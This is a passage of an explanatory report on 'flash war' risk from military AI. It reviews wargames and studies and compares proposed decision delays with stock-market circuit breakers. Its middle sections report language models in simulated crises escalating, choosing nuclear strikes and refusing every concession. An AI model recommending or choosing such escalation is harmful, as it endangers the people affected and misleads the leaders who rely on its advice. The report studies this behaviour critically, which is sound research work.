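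Some weapons leave much less time. Price and colleagues note that once a person switches the automatic gun on many American warships to automatic mode, it fires at anything it identifies as a target, friendly or hostile. An American torpedo can also home in on an unintended ship that enters the search area set by the crew that fired it.

These weapons do not form a feedback loop by themselves, because two air-defence guns facing each other have nothing to shoot at until somebody launches a missile or an aircraft. But Altmann and Sauer say that some advanced automatic systems already shoot back at the source of incoming fire. If two hostile forces put such systems opposite each other and left both on automatic, one stray shell could start an exchange that continued until one side ran out of ammunition or switched its system off.

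In cyberspace, programs can attack and counter-attack with almost no travel time. As of 2018, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons did not cover autonomous cyber systems, and Price and colleagues wanted it to cover those that could cause physical damage. Cyber-attacks are limited, though, because breaking into a well-defended network may take months of preparation and the victim can often repair the damage.

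A fast automated exchange can lead to a slower and more dangerous crisis. If automatic cyber-attacks disrupted a country's nuclear command network, its leaders might think an enemy was preparing a first strike. They could have hours to decide how to respond, but with unreliable communications and missing data. Ruhl (2022) argues in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* that much of the danger from military AI comes from its effect on the likelihood of great-power conflict and nuclear war. On that view, the first automated exchange could be dangerous even if it did little direct damage.

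### Where a flash war is most and least plausible

In the least plausible version, machines take two countries from peace to nuclear war or invasion without any leader deciding to fight. Armies move too slowly for that, and nuclear powers have strong reasons to keep humans in control of launch decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that helped fund earlier US-China talks about AI, says the position entered US law a few weeks later. But in the 2018 story and Johnson's versions of it, human leaders authorised the nuclear exchange, so the agreement would not have prevented it.

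A crisis in which leaders move towards war over an hour or two on the advice of software is more plausible, because it needs no new weapons and commanders already use AI to sort intelligence. But leaders on both sides would still have to accept bad advice several times in a row without asking for other evidence or contacting each other.

The most plausible flash war is a local exchange between drones, weapons that return fire automatically, or cyber systems, during a crisis or war that people have already started. Both sides would need their systems on automatic and within reach of each other. Most exchanges would probably end when the weapons ran out. The danger is greatest near a crewed warship or a nuclear base, where a few seconds of unintended fighting could do damage that a government would feel it had to answer.

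## What wargames and experiments show about speed and escalation

Price and colleagues chose how their fictional wars would end, and so did Johnson. In a wargame, the designers write the rules and opening events, but the players decide what happens next, so the ending can surprise the designers. Researchers have also presented crisis scenarios to survey respondents and to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

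To find out whether speed causes escalation, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times, giving some players less time to respond than others. Nearly all the published studies change something else, such as the wording of the crisis or the model that plays it. They can show how readily people or software escalate, but not whether having less time makes them more likely to do so.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

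The most direct evidence comes from a RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors. The players fought a conflict with crewed and uncrewed systems, and set their machines to different levels of autonomy. The paper concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

This is a weak test of speed itself, because it was one exploratory game with no slower version of the same conflict for comparison. In any such game, much of what an autonomous weapon does when it meets something unexpected also depends on the rules. The result supports the claim that speed can cause escalation, but it is little evidence of how often it would.

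The players also showed resolve by giving machines more autonomy, much as they might have by moving troops to a border. Commanders may therefore give up decision time to send a message, even when they don't need the speed. Wong and her co-authors expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, so the message may also be misunderstood.

### People escalate without fast machines

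People in crisis games often escalate at a human pace. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, ran games about a conflict that threatened to become a regional war. *The Coming Storm* reports that most participants felt a pull to escalate in every scenario, although they did not expect to gain much by it.

The US Department of Defense (2014) recorded a clear case of inadvertent escalation in a simulated war between China, Japan and the United States. The Chinese side avoided hitting American forces, but didn't realise that its other attacks were enough to bring the United States in. The Americans then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's red line. The United States and Japan were slower than China because they wanted different things and had to negotiate. Their slowness did not prevent the escalation, and the department's summary suggested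 studying how the alliance could respond faster.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran crisis games that tested how people respond to a weakness in the enemy's defences, rather than to a lack of time. The players were military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a way to break into the computer networks that controlled the enemy's nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that many of these groups used it, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of them launched a nuclear attack.

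The Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, has also built games around ambiguous events. In one player's briefing (Hoover Institution, 2023), a Chinese military exercise near Taiwan looks like a rehearsal for invasion, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier group from Japan. Players who misread such a situation can start a war without any help from software, so if a language model escalates in the same situation, its speed is not the obvious explanation.

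### Trusting machines and threatening with them

The argument for delay assumes that people would use extra time to check a machine's advice. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment that tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants tried to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

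The experiment tested trust in advice, not the effect of speed. Its participants were members of the public who were not under fire, so officers in combat might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that what people know about AI affects how well they would use a pause. An officer with a day's training on a new system might use one less well than an officer who has never seen the system.

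*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that chatbots will make automation bias worse. A language model's answers read as though a person had thought them through, so leaders may trust them as they would a careful adviser. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the 2026 false report about the Chinese ship.

Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people react when an enemy puts its nuclear weapons under automated control. They surveyed British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. Some respondents read a vague warning, some read an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, and some read that an automated system would carry out the threat.

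Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three surveys also contained some evidence, which Schwartz and Horowitz call somewhat inconsistent, that automation made a threat more credible or more effective than the same threat under human control. The reasoning is that a machine will carry out its program even when a leader might lose their nerve.

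Automating the threat had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with a vague warning, an automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending. The public also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but the members of parliament did not. If politicians underestimate that risk, they may be too willing to build such systems.

These surveys measure opinions about automation without time pressure or an opponent, and people may act differently in a real crisis. They still give a reason to doubt that governments will want delay. A country that automates its response to look determined would weaken its threat by giving a person time to cancel the response.

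### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The best-known study of how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action at the nuclear level with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action had changed knew the change was accidental.

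Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. That figure includes every action above a certain level, including some threats to attack cities when no weapon was fired, so the share of games with a nuclear explosion may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident, and Gemini chose it once.

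No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne thinks the models may use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that has restrained human leaders. He suggests they may have made no concessions either because training allows models to learn escalation but not surrender, or because they reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation.

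A simpler explanation is that the scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so the games partly measure how well the models learned to win under these rules.

### What the deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, victory went to the side with more territory. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 percent.

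GPT-5.2 crossed the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. (A game against itself counts as two appearances.) A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Claude typically escalated to the threat against cities with or without a deadline.

The difference in GPT-5.2's behaviour is probably real, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them.

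| Scenario | Turn limit | What the briefing told the models |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 40 | Allies will defect if you look weak |
| Power transition | 40 | A rising power is challenging a declining one |
| Resources | 15 | Whoever holds more territory at the end takes everything |
| Standoff | 12 | Each day of inaction strengthens the opponent |
| Regime survival | 20 | Defeat means the end of your government and your country's independence |
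| First strike | 15 | The side that strikes first will probably survive |

A model that is told it must strike first or be destroyed has a reason to attack even if it has unlimited time. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, long before the fifteen-turn limit. Half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early. In one of the fastest games, two copies of Claude played without a deadline and finished in seven turns, and one of them ordered several nuclear strikes on the fifth.

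Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he thinks the deadline mattered because GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across several scenarios. Some of the timing supports this view. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. It also became more aggressive in the resources scenario, where the briefing described no threat to the country's survival.

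But a deadline of this kind does not give a player less time to think. GPT-5.2 went through the same steps of assessment and prediction on its last turn as on its first. The deadline acted like an ultimatum, because a losing position was about to become permanent. Giving both sides more time for each move would not change this, because the game would still end on the same turn. Payne's result is better evidence against cornering an opponent than for slowing machines down.

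### Whether the models or the games are aggressive

A smaller experiment suggests that the rules matter a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and at first they also set their own goals.

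In the first version, the players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

They ran each version only a few times, so the difference could be partly luck. Their game also differed from Payne's in both the free choice of moves and the free choice of goals, and they do not know which difference mattered. Still, the result is evidence against treating nuclear escalation as a fixed habit of language models. It also matters in practice, because a real government would normally give its software a goal.

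In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample but a simpler task. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and some of the wording. They gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

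The share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but only 1.9 percent of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These figures look far lower than Payne's 95 percent, but a game gives each player many chances to escalate. Suppose both players choose to use nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of their decisions, and each decision is independent of the others. A game of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's, contains 32 decisions. The chance of at least one nuclear strike is then

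1 − (1 − 0.019)³² ≈ 0.46

So a choice that looks rare in a questionnaire could occur in nearly half of such games. This is only an illustration, because each choice in a real crisis depends on earlier ones.

The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same question agreeing in only 43 percent of the escalation cases. A commander who receives an alarming recommendation could therefore take a few seconds to ask again and see whether the answer changes. Agreement would not prove the answer right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. League and Dawson make this point about running a wargame repeatedly with a biased model. In their simulations of Napoleon's wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

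Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences warning that the country's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models became more likely to recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. But the measure of escalation included harsh words and economic pressure, so the result is weak evidence about war. Reminding the models of norms strongly reduced escalation.

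In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the speed of the decision was the same in both languages. The nine models tested read the history of a conflict over an invented resource and chose one final move. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and using them would win the game without any risk of retaliation.

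### What became of the early results

Schneider co-wrote two 2024 studies that started much of this research. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run fictional countries and found that most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the other, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive and shifted when the scenario changed.

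The models in both studies are now several generations old. Newer models can still escalate, but later work gives less support to the idea that AI has a general bias towards war. The newer models differ from each other and often from their own earlier answers, and League and Dawson's players avoided nuclear war until they had a reason to want victory. The comparison with human experts is still valuable because few other studies include one. Without it, we can't tell whether a high rate of escalation comes from a reckless model or from a scenario that would push almost anyone towards war.

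### The missing experiment

RAND's wargame is the main evidence here that speed itself increases escalation. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is weaker evidence and concerns a different kind of time pressure. The other studies show that people and models can be aggressive, that automation can make threats more believable, or that a model's advice depends on how someone asks for it. None of them compares the same crisis with and without an imposed delay.

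Part of the problem is that most simulations move in turns. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with civilian emergencies, notes that simulators of this kind usually make every participant act on a shared clock. This tends to spread out activity that often comes in bursts in real life. It also prevents one side from making ten moves while the other is still thinking about the first, which is what people fear in a flash war.

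A proper test of delay would let each side act as soon as it was ready, then repeat the crisis with a compulsory wait before any use of force. New information would have to keep arriving during the wait, because a model given the same false report twice has no basis for changing its decision. Some warnings should be false and others real. If all were false, waiting would always look wise, and the experiment would leave out cases in which a side lost its forces because it waited.

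The researchers would also need to keep the objectives, the wording and the model the same. Otherwise they could repeat the problem with Payne's deadlines, where the story changed along with the time limit. They would have to decide whether a longer wait means fewer moves in the crisis. In the calculation above, halving the number of decisions to 16 lowers the chance of a nuclear strike from 46 to 26 percent, even though the players are just as aggressive. That benefit would disappear if the crisis lasted twice as long.

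If 30 percent of crises escalated without a delay and 15 percent with one, such an experiment would need about 120 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Running that many games would cost far less with language models than with generals and officials. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs of a single model would be enough to study how goals and the format of moves affect escalation, and a compulsory delay could be tested with a similar number. Researchers would then need a smaller set of games with human players to check whether people use the extra time in the same way as the models.

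## Delays built into markets and what they did

Stock exchanges have used compulsory delays in real emergencies since the late 1980s. Exchanges and economists have developed four main kinds.

| Device | What sets it off | How long it lasts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | 15 minutes at 7 and 13 percent, the rest of the day at 20 | Stops trading in every share |
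| Price band | One share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds | Five minutes | Stops trading in that share |
| Speed bump | Every order | 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) at the American exchange IEX | Holds up every order by the same amount |
| Frequent batch auction | A clock | Perhaps a tenth of a second | Treats all orders in the same interval as simultaneous |

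Halts and price bands give people time to think. Speed bumps and batch auctions are much too short for that. They are meant to make speed less profitable.

### Halting the whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that a market without planned halts would stop anyway, through "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". American exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers a year after the crash.

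The fullest history of these rules is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges wrote it at the SEC's request, with advisers from six investment and trading firms, so they were judging their own rules.

Exchanges have struggled to find the right trigger for halting trading. In 1988 the first trigger was a fall of 250 points, which was then 12 percent. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in 1997, but that October a fall of only 4.5 percent stopped the market. They decided this was too sensitive and moved the first trigger to 10 percent. The crash of May 2010 came close to 10 percent without reaching it, and it happened after 2:30 p.m., when the rules no longer allowed a halt at that level. The reforms that followed set the present triggers of 7, 13 and 20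 percent. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

### Price bands for single shares

The same reforms introduced price bands. Exchanges set each share's band around its average price over the previous five minutes, according to *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a summary by the law firm Sidley. The band's width depends on the type of security, its price and the time of day.

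Suppose a share has averaged $100 and its band is 5 percent wide on each side, so nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If sellers are offering it at $95 and nobody buys, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take those shares within 15 seconds, trading continues, so one badly placed order doesn't have to stop the market. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and restarts it with an auction.

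A price band moves with a share's recent average price, so a share can lose half its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. A market-wide halt depends on the size of the market's fall rather than its speed.

### Taking away the reward for speed

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, but a fast trader's order to buy arrives one microsecond earlier. Most exchanges handle messages in order of arrival, so the fast trader gets the shares and gains $100.

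A speed bump alone would not change this. IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, so both messages would come out in the same order they went in. The delay helps because IEX can reprice some offers itself, without sending the change through the coil. If the market maker has told the exchange to keep the offer in line with prices elsewhere, the exchange can raise it while the fast trader's order is still in the cable. Fixed-price offers don't get this protection.

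In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change, frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the example, the cancellation and the order to buy would almost always arrive in the same interval, so the offer would be gone before the auction began. The fast trader's lead would matter only if the interval happened to end in the one microsecond between the two messages. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so the average value of the lead falls to

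$100 × 1/100,000 = $0.001

If the market maker failed to cancel in time, several fast traders might want the shares. They would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $10.10 and leave little profit for any of them.

A 15-minute halt only interrupts the race to trade first. Trading restarts with one auction, but then the exchange goes back to handling messages in order of arrival, and a lead of one microsecond is again worth $100. Batch auctions held ten times a second, on the other hand, give nobody time to find out why prices are falling. If programs respond to each fall by selling more, the price can drop at every auction.

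### Four halts in March 2020

American exchanges halted the whole market four times in eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at the 7 percent trigger.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

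The index fell further after every halt. This does not mean the halts failed. Unlike the false tweet that the Associated Press corrected in 2013, the bad news was real, and a pause could not correct it. The largest gains of those two weeks came on days when governments and central banks acted or traders expected them to. On 17 March, for example, the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and the index rose 6 percent.

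The MWCB Working Group judged the halts by whether trading stayed orderly. Prices were less volatile shortly after each reopening, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market "without causing harm". But it compared the four days with other, mostly less turbulent days, so it could not show what would have happened on those four days without a halt. Trading is often most volatile just after the market opens, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. The 16 March halt began before most large companies' shares had traded, so it mainly delayed the opening rather than interrupting a panic.

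*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to isolate the effect of circuit breakers with a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading also increased, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which supports the idea that a pause brings in buyers.

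In an article from MIT's Sloan business school, Hui Chen, a finance professor at the university, questioned whether the market had needed so many pauses while it was absorbing a major economic shock.

### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins. If enough traders do so, they push the price down to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

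The standard example is the circuit breaker that China's securities regulator introduced after violent price swings in 2015. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both levels, falling the last two percentage points only seven minutes after trading resumed. The index reached both levels again on 7 January, and the session lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

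The American halt of October 1997 had gone much the same way. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the fall had reached about 7 percent, which closed the market until the next morning. In both countries the second trigger was less than three percentage points below the first, and reaching it ended trading for the day. Under the rules of 2020, the second trigger was six points below the first and would have brought only another 15-minute pause, but the index never reached it.

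*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics and everyone has the same information. Its model has two investors, one more optimistic about the shares than the other.

1. The optimist borrows money to buy extra shares. This is safe as long as the optimist can sell quickly if the price falls.
2. Once the market closes, the optimist can't sell and might be unable to repay the loan. The optimist must therefore have given up the borrowed position by the moment of closure.
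3. The only buyer is the pessimist, who will pay only what a pessimist thinks the shares are worth. The price at closure has to fall to that level.
4. The optimist sees this coming and starts selling earlier. Prices swing more as they approach the trigger, which makes them more likely to reach it.

The extra volatility is worst when pessimists own little of the market. Prices then mostly reflect the optimists' views, so they have further to fall when the pessimists' views alone set them. The model also implies that large falls become more common once traders know a breaker exists. A trigger chosen using price records from before the breaker may therefore be reached more often than those records suggest.

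In the basic model, the market stays shut until the end of the period, so the model fits China's 7 percent rule better than it fits a 15-minute pause, which an investor with a loan can more easily survive. The 2017 draft concluded that a breaker left investors worse off. The version in the Journal of Finance, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), is more cautious. A halt stops both trading to share risk and irrational speculation. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a breaker can help or harm overall, depending on which of these is the main reason people trade.

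A second model, in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also produces a magnet effect. The paper suggests that exchanges could weaken it by halting trade when prices become too volatile, instead of when they reach a set level.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and his co-authors found support for their predictions in E-mini prices from 2013 to 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices in March 2020 fell faster as they neared the trigger. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found instead that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

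The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. One of its arguments is weak. It reasoned that the 7 percent level did not attract prices, because the index kept falling after the halts. But the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a trigger, and they could fall quickly towards it and still fall further afterwards. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 percent, less than one percentage point from a halt, and then turned back.

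The four halts are a poor test of the magnet effect. On the three mornings when the market stopped within minutes of opening, E-mini futures had already fallen to their overnight limit, so there was hardly time for a rush towards the trigger. The index approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March, when it took about two hours. The magnet effect is most believable where the next trigger is close and would shut the market for a long time.

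### Funds that nobody could price

Delays can also do harm by hiding information. Market makers estimate what an exchange-traded fund, such as SPY, is worth by adding up the current prices of its holdings, and they buy the fund when it trades below that total. If a delay leaves many of those holdings without a current price, market makers have to guess what the fund is worth.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy were pulling down markets around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that before American exchanges opened, the E-mini futures contract had fallen to its limit of 5 percent below the last close. Because its price could go no lower, traders could no longer use it to judge how much further shares might fall. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that when the exchanges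 opened, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by funds from starting to trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

Fund prices then plunged, and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, which means many funds stopped, restarted and stopped again. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the S&P 500 never fell far enough, so everything else kept trading during these pauses.

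*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that fund prices moved so far because trading surged while traders withdrew their standing offers, so the pauses did not start the trouble. Missing prices from New York can't fully explain the moves, since QQQ, a fund of companies listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange, was also extremely volatile. But *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (Compliance Week, 2016) reports that the exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways. They later agreed on common procedures.

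### The fall of sterling in 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost almost 9 percent of its value against the dollar in less than a minute. Most currency trading takes place on platforms without circuit breakers, but the CME, which runs the sterling futures market, has them. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), an investigation for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared the futures market with the main currency platform.

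| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound begins to fall from $1.26 |
| 00:07:15 | It reaches $1.24, and the CME pauses futures trading for ten seconds |
| 00:07:29 | Futures fall to their daily limit, and nobody can trade them at a lower price |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20 elsewhere, and several platforms run out of orders to buy it |
| 00:07:41 | It touches $1.149 |
| 00:09:29 | The CME halts futures for two minutes |
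| 00:20 | The pound has settled about 2.2 percent below its starting price |

The price reached its low 26 seconds after the first pause, and futures traded without restriction for only about four of those seconds. Some market makers on other platforms based their own prices on the futures price and traded futures to limit their risk. Without a reliable price, many programs offered worse terms or stopped trading. Firms' own halts lasted between two and 30 minutes, and many programs could restart only after a manager overrode the safeguard.

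The pause may have deepened the fall, but the evidence cannot settle whether it did. The pound had been dropping for 12 seconds before the CME acted. The investigators could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the price moves that triggered it, and Bank of England staff wrote in Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) that the weight of each cause was hard to judge. There was also a lot of automatic selling. Banks that had sold currency options, and clients with stop orders, may have needed to sell as much as £3.5 billion as the price fell, compared with the just over £2 billion that the two venues together traded in the ten minutes around the crash.

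The BIS cautiously compares the episode with trading in American shares in August 2015. In both cases, halting trading in some parts of a market but not others may have made the disorder worse.

### When a halt helps

The most orderly halts, those of March 2020, followed a single rule that applied to everyone. When the S&P 500 fell by a set percentage, trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Nobody in the currency market had the power to stop all trading. Dealers did not even feel able to agree afterwards on the lowest price, because they feared that discussing it would break competition law.

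A halt also has to reach everyone at nearly the same moment, since anyone who can still trade may profit from those who cannot. Even in 2020, the stock exchanges stopped on an automatic signal, but the CME did not receive it and halted its futures by hand after its staff heard the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The New York Stock Exchange had opened the call before each halt began, which probably shortened the delay.

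Traders need to know how the market will reopen. American exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, and each real halt ended with an auction at a time everyone knew. Some firms were unsure during the first halt because exchanges had different rules for entering and cancelling orders. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because of practice, though prices had also fallen more gradually that day. The CME has since agreed to restart futures five minutes before shares, so that traders can see a price before they commit themselves.

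Halting linked markets together is safest, although halting only one has sometimes worked. The CME stopped only the E-mini in May 2010, and other markets recovered with it. A study of the London Stock Exchange, summarised by Markets Media, found that when the exchange pauses a share and holds an auction, trading mostly stops on rival venues that are still open, then recovers fairly quickly. In these cases other traders seem to wait for the market that usually sets the price. But the CME normally handled only 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading, and programs with orders to sell at any price would not wait for it.

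China's circuit breaker shows that these conditions are not enough. A single regulator imposed it, it stopped the whole stock market at once, and the rules for reopening were public. But it failed, probably because traders who had just sat through one halt could see that a further fall of two percentage points would trigger a much longer one.

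## Proposals to build delay into military AI

Market halts worked best when one authority could stop everybody, and no such authority exists in war. Military proposals therefore put the delay inside each weapon, command post or decision. Most of them rest on the same argument:

1. People need time to understand a situation before they can judge a machine's advice about it.
2. Military competition takes that time away, because each side fears being slower than the other.
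3. Acts that nobody can undo deserve the most careful judgement.
4. Armed forces should therefore require a delay before such acts, because commanders under pressure will not create one themselves.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026), Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini distinguish two ways that competition leaves people short of time. The shortage can be inherent, as when a missile is on its way, or superiors can create it by expecting people to keep up with the software. A compulsory delay does much less harm in the second case, because no enemy is about to strike.

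The proposals differ mainly in what starts the delay.

| What starts the delay | Proposal | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's recommendation to use lethal force | Five-second floor | At least five seconds |
| Fighting that grows too fast | Battlefield circuit breaker | Unspecified |
| An act that would be hard to undo | Strategic latency | A set time, after which the weapon aborts |
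| A weapon's request to attack a target | Human circuit breaker | As long as a person takes to answer |
| A decision that an institution has marked for review | Institutional friction | Minutes to days |

### Five seconds before firing

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the simplest rule in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. It would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time, so an officer can comply by glancing at a recommendation and approving it. The group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to write the five-second minimum into law.

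The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when there is no urgent need to fire. It would exempt weapons that intercept projectiles in flight, such as C-RAM and Trophy, which protects tanks by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

Viteznik thinks the rule would impose little burden. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, already leaves its supervisors a few seconds to intervene, and many other systems lag because they have little computing power near the fighting. She accepts that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed.

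The proposal is unclear about whether the weapon fires when the five seconds run out. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants human approval to become the normal requirement, but also describes the five seconds as a window before "autonomous lethal engagement". If the weapon fires unless somebody objects, an attack could go ahead because the officer was still confused when the time ran out.

### Where the seconds come from

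Viteznik chose a five-second delay based on three thresholds. She writes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that waiting starts to have real drawbacks at around ten. The three- and seven-second figures come from research on drivers taking back control of self-driving cars, and the ten-second figure comes from an experiment on how soldiers identify targets.

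In the main driving study, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 young drivers animated clips of motorway traffic, each one to 20 seconds long. After each clip, the drivers placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were going faster or slower than their own. The paper also reviews earlier experiments, in which the time needed varied a great deal with the task.

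| What the driver had to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Avoid a hazard after taking over the car | Few managed it safely with 2 seconds; 5 or 8 were much safer |
| Remember how many cars were nearby | Little improvement after 7 seconds |
| Notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as someone already driving | At least 8 seconds |
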